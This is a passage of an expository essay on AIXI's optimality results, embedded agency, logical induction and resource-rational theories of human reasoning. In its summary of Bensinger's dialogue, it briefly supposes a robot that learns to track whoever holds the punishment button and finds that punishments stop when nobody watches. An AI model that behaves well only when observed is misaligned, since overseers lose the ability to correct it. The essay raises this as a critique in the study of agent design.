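Here h_t is the history before step t, V* is the value of the best possible play from that point on, and V^π is the value of the agent's own play. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets this weaker standard in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it doesn't, because in some environments it permanently stops exploring.

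An agent that never chooses at random cannot meet the stronger standard. Suppose such an agent values each reward 1% less than the one before, so that about a quarter of the total weight falls on the next 29 steps. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives nothing. To meet the standard there, the agent must eventually stop making runs of 29 "downs", because each run loses about a quarter of the value it could have had. A second environment is identical except that, from that point on, 29 "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent no longer makes such runs, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and makes the same choices. In the second, it gets ½ per step forever when it could have had a discounted average of about ¾.

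No deterministic program can meet even the weaker standard in every computable environment, however fast its hardware. For any such program, there is a computable environment that runs the same program and gives a reward of 0 for the action it chooses and 1 for any other. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an incomputable agent that does meet the weaker standard, provided that rewards lose value at a constant rate. This agent acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history, but at step n it has a probability of 1/n of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log n steps. On average, it spends well under 200 of its first million steps exploring. They also proved that, for some more far-sighted ways of valuing the future, no agent meets the weaker standard.

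Randomness also makes it possible to avoid the stronger result. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent with a bounded horizon that acts optimally in the limit with probability 1. The agent decides at random whether to explore. The probability of exploring goes to zero as there is less left to learn, so the expected loss from exploring at any moment also goes to zero.

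It is doubtful that an agent should meet these standards. An agent that walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal from then on, because no other choice would help. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), an agent in an unknown environment that may contain traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes the same point about three agents whose clever exploration methods all get them destroyed or incapacitated. It also analyzes a much simplified AIXI with only a few hypotheses. For this agent, exploring once is better than never exploring, but after it explores at step 100, any further exploration lowers its expected reward. AIXI is right to stop exploring according to its own prior, so the theorems about exploration count against AIXI only if something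 is wrong with that prior.

### A prior that enforces a habit

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how wrong a prior can be while still meeting every formal requirement. Choose any computable policy π, such as always pressing the left button. Let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture of environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but never pays anything again once the agent departs from π. Then build a new mixture:

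$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is as universal as the old one. If ε is 0.1, the agent is 91% sure that departing from π leads to hell. It therefore expects at most 9% of the maximum reward from any other action, so it follows π as long as it expects more than 10% from π. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

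Experience never corrects it, because ν and ξ predict the same observations while the agent obeys, so Bayes's formula leaves the weights at 91% and 9% forever. The agent could learn more only by disobeying, which it avoids because it expects to be punished. In the heaven-and-hell example, AIXI lost everything through one irreversible choice, but here the real environment may have no traps. If the task is to predict bits and π gets one in three right, AIXI with this prior will do the same, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. It avoids this only if it looks no further than the next reward, because later punishments then don't affect its choices.

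Solomonoff induction doesn't have this problem. Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed amount to its total error, because the predictor receives each bit regardless of what it predicted. AIXI learns to predict only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it may never learn what other actions would have led to.

### What the Legg-Hutter score ranks

The Legg-Hutter score uses the same weights as the prior, so it also depends on the reference machine. To make AIXI score badly, Leike and Hutter look up its first action and build an environment in which that action leads to hell (zero reward forever) and any other leads to heaven (maximum reward forever). If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also show that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, one can choose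 a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

The claim that AIXI sets the upper limit on intelligence holds only relative to a prior, as Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also shows. AIXI always gets the highest score if the examiner uses AIXI's own reference machine, but it can score near the bottom if the examiner uses another.

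Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal. Suppose a rival does better than agent A in some environment. The two must then act differently after some history. A short program can reproduce that history, then reward an agent forever if it takes A's next action and never if it takes the rival's. The rival does worse than A in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well in all of them. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine.

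One theorem in their paper supports the convergence claim. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history of up to 1,000 steps would score within 0.00005 of AIXI. A program can contain any finite table, so some program can come as close as we like to AIXI's score, but nobody could fill in the table without first running AIXI.

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so dogmatic priors can't be ruled out just because the machines behind them seem contrived. Requiring that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine can imitate each other with short programs doesn't exclude these priors. With ε at 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and the ordinary machine can imitate the dogmatic one with a short program if the policy is simple. The requirement also assumes that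 one already knows which machine is ordinary. Markus Müller tried to avoid this assumption in 2010 by weighting machines according to how easily they imitate one another, but no stable set of weights exists.

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett has made a related argument, that the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on what interprets the language it is stated in. On this view, simplicity alone is no guide to what the world is like. Bennett would instead choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, roughly the one that rules out the least.

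### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's prior covers only environments that a program can simulate, and AIXI is incomputable, so none of those environments contains it. AIXItl has a similar gap because it is larger than any program it considers. Both therefore treat their choices as coming from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares this to playing a video game, where the player sees the screen and presses buttons but isn't in the game.

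*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that a physical AIXI would behave foolishly. The essay is a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI. Rob's main worry is that a robot running AIXI might drop an anvil on its head to see what happens, because it has no hypothesis in which its thinking depends on its hardware.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia suggests punishing the robot whenever it lifts the anvil. Rob answers that it would learn to predict the person holding the punishment button, not the danger, and would find out that punishments stop when nobody is watching. Xia then suggests adding hypotheses in which the agent's experience ends. Rob replies that AIXI would give them little weight, because a program that reproduces all past observations and then stops is longer than one that reproduces them and carries on.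 People can learn from the deaths of others that they too can die, because they think of themselves as similar. Rob says AIXI could never learn this about itself, even from watching its identical twin die.

Three AIXI researchers replied anonymously. One thought the argument was good philosophy but relevant only to intelligence far beyond the human level. This researcher said that an AIXI with a body would observe that body and model it more and more accurately, though never perfectly, and that people don't understand themselves perfectly either. Another saw no real difference between death and observing "nothing" forever with the lowest reward, which AIXI can certainly represent. This second researcher added that any learner may do something fatal before it learns not to. A reader of the essay made the same point about small children, who survive because their parents watch them.

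Bensinger accepted the point about children but distinguished mistakes caused by too little data from those caused by a biased prior, which more data may not correct. The distinction is fair, and the dogmatic prior is a proven example of the second kind. But nobody has proved that AIXI's usual prior is biased in this way about its own death. Cole Wyeth pointed out in a later comment that the prior includes programs that run forever without further output, so AIXI considers that its observations might end. Wyeth has also suggested a way for AIXI to learn about its hardware safely. AIXI would work out the action it should have taken at each past step and compare it with the action its camera shows. If engineers tamper harmlessly with its circuits, the two will differ, and AIXI can infer that a falling anvil would cause a larger and permanent difference.

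So the anvil may be the weaker half of Bensinger's case. The other half concerns things that AIXI can't represent accurately even with unlimited data, such as an agent as capable as itself or an upgrade to its own reasoning. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant took up this wider problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it reasons about. It has no fixed channels for input and output, it is smaller than the world it has to model, it can reason about and change itself, and its parts might work against each other. An optimal agent is usually defined by comparing the results of different actions by the same agent in the same environment. If the agent is part of the environment, it is not obvious what it means to change the action and keep the environment the same.

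### Uncertainty about what follows

An agent smaller than its world also can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs. AIXI is uncertain about which program is running its environment, but never about what a given program will do. Someone betting on a remote digit of π, as in Savage's example, may know a short program that computes the digits and still have no idea which digit to bet on. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory can't represent it, because every consistent set of probabilities gives the right digit a probability of 1.

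The market theorems of 2016 offer a different ideal for such an agent, called a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a market in which each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On a day when the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell its shares for 50 cents. A trader must not be able to make unlimited profits at limited risk with a polynomial-time strategy, which is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

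Two examples show how this one condition has so many consequences. If the price of a statement kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy one share each time it was below 40 and sell it each time it was above 60. The trader would make at least 20 cents per cycle, and the profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices have to converge. Or suppose a logical inductor priced "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for an endless series of digits too remote to compute in time, and one in ten of them turned out to be a 7. A trader who kept selling these shares, and waited for old bets to settle before making new ones, would gain ten cents a share on average. The price therefore has to approach ten cents, which is a sensible probability for a digit one can't compute.

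The computable procedure in *Logical Induction* (2016) works through a list of all the traders, adding more each day and limiting their losses. It then combines their orders and searches for prices at which the combined orders could gain almost nothing. Unlike AIXI, this is an ideal that a machine could meet exactly.

But meeting the criterion guarantees nothing by any particular date. If a logical inductor's prices for the first million days were replaced with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days and the criterion forbids only unlimited profits. A reasoner could therefore satisfy the criterion and still give meaningless probabilities for any finite length of time. The criterion also doesn't specify how to act on the probabilities.

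### Letting the environment run the agent

The most radical repair is also one of the earliest. In 2012 Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment itself computes. They did this in two steps. In the first, the agent's code and memory sit inside the environment, which can read and rewrite them, but a separate machine of unlimited power still does the agent's thinking. No agent can then do well everywhere, since an environment can recognise a particular agent's code and pay it nothing. In the second step the separate machine disappears:

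$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right]$$

Here π₁ is the agent's initial program, which has at most l bits and is the only thing to be chosen. π_t is whatever the part of the environment that first held this program contains at step t. The probabilities ρ describe how the environment changes, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations. It also has no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing gets done.

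Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial square may have to detect and avoid them. That square needn't contain any representation of its goal, and neither need Russell and Subramanian's optimal programs.

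This is close to bounded optimality, except that the machine is now part of the environment and the agent can damage or improve it. AIXI isn't a candidate because it doesn't fit into l bits, so the ceiling claim for AIXI doesn't apply to this measure. The best initial program is a finite string that a computer could store, but if ρ is a universal mixture like Solomonoff's, no program can calculate which string it is. Wyeth and Hutter think the measure captures all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

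### Predicting one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct fix, which they call joint AIXI: AIXI predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but apparently nobody had proved it.

In one environment, the reward copies the action, 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this quickly. For joint AIXI's mixture, there is a sequence of actions that prevents it from ever learning the rule properly, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls towards zero. This happens because some programs stop producing output, which means Solomonoff's probabilities don't quite add up to 1. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the mixture eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether something similar holds for environments with randomness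 is an open problem, and the rescaled probabilities are harder to compute because no program can approximate them from below.

The negative result is limited because it depends on a sequence of actions chosen to cause trouble, which joint AIXI might never take. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

They have more confidence in reflective oracles, an idea developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output a 1 with probability greater than p?", and the program in question may itself use the oracle. The oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. For example, a program could ask whether it will output a 1 with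 probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answered. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output a 0, and if it always said no, the program would always output a 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs a 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

With such an oracle, AIXI's hypotheses can include every environment that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. An AIXI that uses the oracle is such a program, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class. When two of these agents interact, each one's hypotheses include a correct description of the other. Game theorists call this a grain of truth, and the theorem that a Bayesian's predictions converge to the truth requires it.

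No program can compute a reflective oracle. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that one is limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answers until it settles on the right ones, although there is no way to tell when it has. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this from oracles for two symbols to oracles for larger alphabets. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is better than any known result for exact AIXI, which may be a level harder to compute. So an agent that can represent itself is, surprisingly, no further from a real program than one that can't. They also consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would reason about improving its own computing, one of Bensinger's original complaints.

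In November 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, including Hutter, combined these ideas in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, so its actions can be evidence about what others will do.

The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent will defect, since that scores more whatever the copy does. An embedded agent considers what each of its choices suggests the copy will do. If it thinks the copy will match it with probability p, it expects 3p points from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates whenever p is above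 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this evidential reasoning is rational, since choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

The paper also gives a reason for an agent to expect others to be similar to it. Describing two agents that run the same 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of that length takes about 2,000. A prior that favours short programs therefore favours universes in which agents resemble each other. The paper proves that under such a prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment.

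These agents need a reflective oracle to include themselves among their hypotheses, so no program can run them exactly. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected with those of others. Those beliefs could still be mistaken about actions the agent never tries, as they are for an AIXI with a dogmatic prior. The theorem about similarity also leaves open whether two agents will start out cooperating. It guarantees some connection between an agent and the others, but whether that connection is strong enough to pass 71% depends on the prior, and therefore on the reference machine.

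## Human reasoning and whether being nearer the ideal is better, 2011 to 2026

Psychologists have to explain minds that already exist, so they can't fix a fault by defining a better agent, as AIXI's theorists could. In perception, movement and everyday prediction, people often come close to an ideal Bayesian reasoner. But in many other experiments they break the laws of logic and probability in predictable ways, which psychologists call cognitive biases. Both findings could be explained if people reason roughly as well as they can, given the time and effort that thinking takes.

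### A price on thinking

The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman set out this idea in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2015). Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, developed it into a general method. They apply Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to people, with the brain as the machine. The best heuristic for a brain B, in a situation s₀ and an environment E, is

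$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbf{E}\left[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B\right] - \mathbf{E}\left[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid h, s_0, B, E\right] \Big)$$

H_B is the set of heuristics this brain can carry out, and u is the utility of the resulting judgement or decision. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (t_h), which mental resources it uses (ρ), and how much those resources would have been worth elsewhere (λ). This extends the rule of choosing the highest q − ct to account for attention and memory as well as time.

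Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved this equation for most decisions, so a person only has to carry out a simple rule. They don't expect the rule to be perfect, because people learn about their environment from limited experience and may need heuristics for choosing among heuristics.

A researcher who uses the method starts with a problem and its ideal solution, then guesses which mental operations people can use and how much time or effort each one takes. The formula then determines the best heuristic, which the researcher compares with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the guess and tries again. In one application, a computer searched for good ways to choose among bets whose payoffs were hidden until the player clicked on them. When one outcome was much more probable than the rest and the stakes were low,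 the best strategy was to uncover only the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that looked good enough. Nobody had described this strategy before, and a follow-up experiment found that people use it for the kind of problem it suits.

People can come close to the best possible result without closely following the best strategy. In a study of planning, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent, but their steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

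### Predicting a late bus

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked people to estimate how many countries there were. People who had seen a high number on the wheel gave higher estimates, although the wheel was obviously irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from such a number, called an anchor, and stop adjusting it too soon.

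If each adjustment takes time, stopping early might be sensible. People should then adjust less when delays are penalized more heavily, and more when errors are. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested this online with 30 people but excluded six who had misunderstood the task. Participants saw ten past departure times of a bus. They then learned when a commuter had reached the stop and clicked on a timeline to predict when the commuter would leave. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points, or one cent. Participants made 20 predictions under each of four payment schemes, which deducted 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, both or neither.

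The researchers fitted a straight line to the predictions to estimate the anchor and how far people moved from it towards the true departure time. Overall, people seemed to start from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and move 41% of the way. For a bus that left 20 minutes late, this gives an average prediction of about 12.7 minutes. The share of the distance that they covered changed with the payment scheme:

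| | Errors free | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

The overall 41% is weak evidence of anchoring. The experimenters' program picked each true departure time at random from those still possible after the commuter arrived, so nobody could have known it. A perfect reasoner with the same information would also have predicted too short a delay for the latest buses and too long for the punctual ones. The differences between the schemes are better evidence, because people had the same kind of information in all of them. In a second experiment, participants first decided whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time. A later stated time raised their average prediction from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes, which suggests that anchors have an effect.

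These results support the idea that people respond to penalties for time and error, but not that they respond in the best way. When people lost points for time but not for errors, they would have earned the most by clicking anywhere immediately, yet they covered a fifth of the distance. Lieder and colleagues also point out that they tested only two levels of penalty for time and two for error, so they can't tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

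More recent evidence makes the case for anchoring as a sensible way to save effort weaker than it looked in 2018. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, December 2025) reported four studies with 898 participants in which having less time did not draw estimates closer to the anchor. In the two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two answers, anchoring disappeared. The bus experiments also used a visual scale, but the designs differ in that the bus experiments charged people for time, while these studies varied how much time they had.

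### A method or a claim about people

In one of the commentaries published alongside Lieder and Griffiths's article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that people plainly don't make the best use of limited resources. They pointed out that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords and that hundreds of people have died taking selfies. They also argued that ordinary forgetting can't be an unavoidable result of how neurons work, because memory tricks can greatly improve recall with practice. They added that the theory is empty if any feature of the brain can count as a limit, because then whatever the brain does is the best it can do.

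Lieder and Griffiths replied that a heuristic can be the best one on average and still sometimes fail badly. They also suggested that human memory may suit problems that mattered in evolution, such as finding one's way, better than it suits ten-digit numbers. The point about averages is right, and it is why Russell and Subramanian assessed programs over many decisions. The point about evolution is riskier, because a researcher who can choose a different environment whenever a prediction fails can rescue almost any model. Lieder and Griffiths accept that choosing which limits to assume carries a similar danger. They recommend measuring people's limits independently, or else testing each model on findings it was not designed to explain.

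Measuring the limits is hard, though. Cvetomir Dimov commented that in many applications of the method, researchers avoid the issue by saying little about the mind's actual capacities. Even a simple experiment involves several mental processes, so the limits of any one are hard to isolate. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that this was a critical bottleneck.

Matteo Colombo asked why anyone *ought* to be resource-rational. The standard arguments for maximising expected utility don't obviously apply to resource-rationality, and it is unclear how far people can depart from the best heuristic before they count as irrational. Lieder and Griffiths answered that expected utility theory justifies their standard, since a resource-rational mind gets as much utility over its lifetime as its abilities allow. Like Russell and Subramanian, they keep the ideal agent's measure of success and change only the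 set of candidates it is applied to.

Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell doubted that the mind has a fixed function to optimise. A cash register's designer can say what it is for, but people keep finding new ways to describe their problems, and each description brings a new purpose. Lieder and Griffiths regard this flexibility as another resource the mind uses to serve the functions it evolved for. But this assumes that those functions are fixed, which is what Szollosi and Newell questioned. No one can use the formula to recommend anything without first specifying the utility function u, which can't be derived from better measurements of the time and effort that thinking takes.

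Another commentator, Rahnev (2020), complained in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans* that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes turned a useful method into a claim that people really are resource-rational. The complaint was fair, since their article says that people's decision mechanisms "appear to be surprisingly resource-rational". They replied that they were only offering a method, and that its successes could show that the assumption was useful but not that it was true. This large concession means that a model's success is not enough to establish the description claim, even when the ideal is a resource-rational mind.

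### One sample or three

When people are asked to predict, for example, the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer is close to an ideal Bayesian reasoner's. But individual answers vary about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of only one or two cakes and based their answer on those. Statisticians often use hundreds or thousands of samples to approximate Bayesian inference, so some psychologists concluded that a mind that uses only two isn't approximating it at all.

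Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, asked how many samples are worth taking. Suppose someone must choose between two options, and the evidence makes the first 70% likely to be right. An ideal reasoner always chooses the first and is right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines a single outcome, and picks whichever option it favours, chooses the first option 70% of the time and the second 30%. This person is right with a probability of

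$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

With three samples, most favour the first option 78.4% of the time, and the choice is right 61.4% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the success rate approaches 70%, so the convergence claim holds.

Now suppose each sample takes one second and acting on the choice takes two. A right choice earns a dollar and a wrong one loses a dollar.

| Samples per choice | Right choices | Average gain per choice | Earnings per hour |
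|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 58.0% | 16.0 cents | $192 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 22.7 cents | $164 |
| 11 | 66.9% | 33.7 cents | $93 |

Each extra pair of samples brings the chooser's accuracy closer to the ideal reasoner's, but earnings fall after the first sample. The best number of samples depends on how long it takes to act. If acting took 20 seconds, seven samples would be best.

People usually don't know that the probability is 70%, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all possible probabilities. With equal gains and losses, taking one sample was best whenever acting took less than ten times as long as sampling. More flexible rules, such as stopping once one option is far enough ahead, needed about as few samples. The theory also predicts that people should take more samples when more is at stake. Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which people gradually shifted towards always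 choosing the more likely option as the payments rose.

This is a good argument against the simplest form of the guidance claim, because the person who takes one sample would earn less by reasoning more like the ideal agent. It also partly answers the complaint that two samples are too few, since it gives a Bayesian reason for using so few. But the calculation assumes that people can draw samples from the correct posterior, and that doing so requires only a little time.

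### Why approximating can be as hard as calculating

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no algorithm can solve every case of it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Exact Bayesian inference is intractable if P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved quickly. Many psychologists had answered that people only approximate Bayesian inference. In 2011, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, argued that this doesn't help, because approximating is intractable too.

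For example, a host has to seat 100 guests at two tables and has a list of trios that must each be split between the tables. Checking a seating plan against the list is easy. But if P ≠ NP, no fast method can tell, for every such list and any number of guests, whether an acceptable plan exists.

Now suppose a machine tosses a coin to decide where each guest sits, then turns on a lamp if the plan is acceptable. There is a 50% chance that the machine is broken, in which case it ignores the plan and turns on the lamp with a probability of 1 in 2¹¹⁰. If the lamp is on, how probable is it that the machine works?

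If there is even one acceptable plan, a working machine turns on the lamp with a probability of at least 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. That is 1,024 times the probability for a broken one, so the machine almost certainly works (over 99.9%). If there is no acceptable plan, the probability that it works is zero. The host could therefore determine whether a plan exists from an estimate within 40 percentage points of the truth or, nearly every time, from one sample from the posterior. If fast approximation were possible for every problem of this kind, the seating problem would also be easy.

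The result for methods that don't use chance assumes only that P ≠ NP. The result for sampling requires the slightly stronger assumption that fast randomised methods can't solve every problem in NP either. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions, though both are unproven. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks is NP-Hard* (Dagum and Luby, 1993) is the standard reference. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) also describes inference as intractable in general, both exactly and by sampling.

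A more specific result relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to be false. It said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Exact inference is fast when each variable has few possible values and the network of dependencies between variables has a low tree-width, a measure of how tangled it is. In *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout asked whether the most probable explanation of some evidence could be approximated quickly without low tree-width. An approximate answer could be an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, resembles it or ranks close to it. Kwisthout proved that if the hypothesis is true, all three kinds of approximation still require low tree-width to be fast.

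In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the hypothesis, found with their AI models. OpenAI's came with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic's appeared as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Kwisthout's theorem still holds as a conditional statement, but its condition is false, so it no longer gives a reason to think these approximations need low tree-width, though they still may. The more general argument of 2011 is unaffected, because P versus NP remains open.

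Kwisthout and colleagues argue only that proposing a sampling algorithm doesn't answer the charge of intractability, since the algorithm can't be both fast and accurate on every input. It might still be both on the problems people actually face, so the brain could use sampling. The lamp example is hard partly because it involves an event that may be too improbable for anyone to see. Kwisthout also found that a randomised method can sometimes be fast in a tangled network if one explanation is much more probable than the rest. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a short note from the machine-learning group Princeton LIPS, adds that some distributions are probably easy to sample from but hard to calculate. In such cases, though, the structure of the problem makes inference feasible, and a psychologist who says that people approximate Bayes still has to identify that structure.

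### Correcting one mistake at a time

Moving towards the ideal can make a bounded agent worse off even when thinking takes no time or effort. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others is not generally the best it can do. For example, a monopoly may charge too much, and so produce too little, while its factory pollutes a river. Breaking up the monopoly corrects the first fault, but output rises and so does pollution. The extra pollution may harm people more than the lower prices and higher output help them.

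Beliefs can have faults that offset each other in the same way. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are the only runners in a race. Someone has credences (degrees of belief) of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 that they will win, respectively, but the evidence supports 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The person notices the mistake about Ann and lowers that credence to 0.4 but leaves the others unchanged.

The credences now add up to 0.9. Suppose the person treats them as fair prices for tickets that pay a dollar if the named runner wins. Anyone can buy all three tickets for 90 cents and collect a dollar whoever wins, so the person is certain to lose 10 cents. Before the correction the prices added up to a dollar, and no set of bets on the race guaranteed a loss.

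The correction may still have been worthwhile. The person's expected score improves from 0.68 to 0.67, measured by the sum of squared errors, as for the two weather forecasters (perfect use of the evidence would give 0.66). The person would also lose less to a bettor who knows the true chances. Before the correction, such a bettor could sell the person a ticket on Ann for 50 cents, though it was worth only 40, and buy one on Ben for 20 cents, though it was worth 30, for an average loss to the person of 20 cents. Now only Ben's ticket has the wrong price, so the average loss is 10 cents.

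The correction therefore helps the person against well-informed opponents but hurts them against uninformed ones who can tell that the credences don't add up. Whether the person is now nearer the ideal depends on what one measures, because the new credences are closer to those the evidence supports but less coherent.

### When less incoherence is better

The philosopher Julia Staffel defends a conditional version of the guidance claim in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). People can't be perfectly coherent, but Staffel argues that they still benefit from reducing their incoherence if they do it in the right way. Glauber De Bona and Staffel show formally in *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018) that as credences move towards coherence along a suitable path, the guaranteed loss shrinks and accuracy improves, whatever turns out to be true.

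The race gives an example of a suitable path. Adding a thirtieth to each of the credences 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 gives the nearest coherent credences by squared distance, about 0.43, 0.23 and 0.33. Moving halfway to them cuts the certain loss from 10 cents to 5 and improves the accuracy score by 0.0025, whoever wins. Moving all the way removes the certain loss and improves the score by about 0.0033 in total.

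The person could also restore coherence by raising the credence in Ann back to 0.5. That removes the certain loss too, but the accuracy score improves if Ann wins and gets worse if she doesn't. Given the evidence, it gets worse by 0.01 on average. Both changes make the person perfectly coherent, but only the first guarantees a gain in accuracy. Advice to "be more coherent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which credences to change.

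This seems to be the best available defence of approximating an ideal. It answers the second-best problem for one ideal, coherence, with a matching measure of accuracy, but it doesn't automatically extend to an agent that falls short in several ways at once. The nearest coherent credences still understate Ben's chances, and only the evidence can correct that. The argument also leaves out the time needed to find the path. Three runners take only a moment's arithmetic, but with a large set of connected beliefs the time might be better spent gathering evidence, as it was when the forecaster with one minute looked out of the window.

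### What ideal norms are for

Even if ideals give unreliable advice, they may have another purpose. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr (2022) defends them by separating two kinds of evaluation. Ideal evaluations ignore human limits and concern what would be purely rational, while non-ideal ones concern standards that most people can meet most of the time. On Carr's account, what people *ought* to believe depends on which standard the context calls for, so the two needn't conflict. In the earlier example, someone with only a few seconds may reasonably give 8,051 a 42% chance of being prime, even though by the ideal standard they ought to be certain that it isn't.

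This protects the ideal from the objection that nobody can meet it. Carr thinks non-ideal standards have their own problem, since they depend on context and convention. Someone has to decide which limits to take as given. It seems right to make allowances for a person who is in a hurry, but less so for one who is lazy or prejudiced. If every limit counts as an excuse, no belief is irrational. Davis and Marcus made a similar point about resource-rational analysis.

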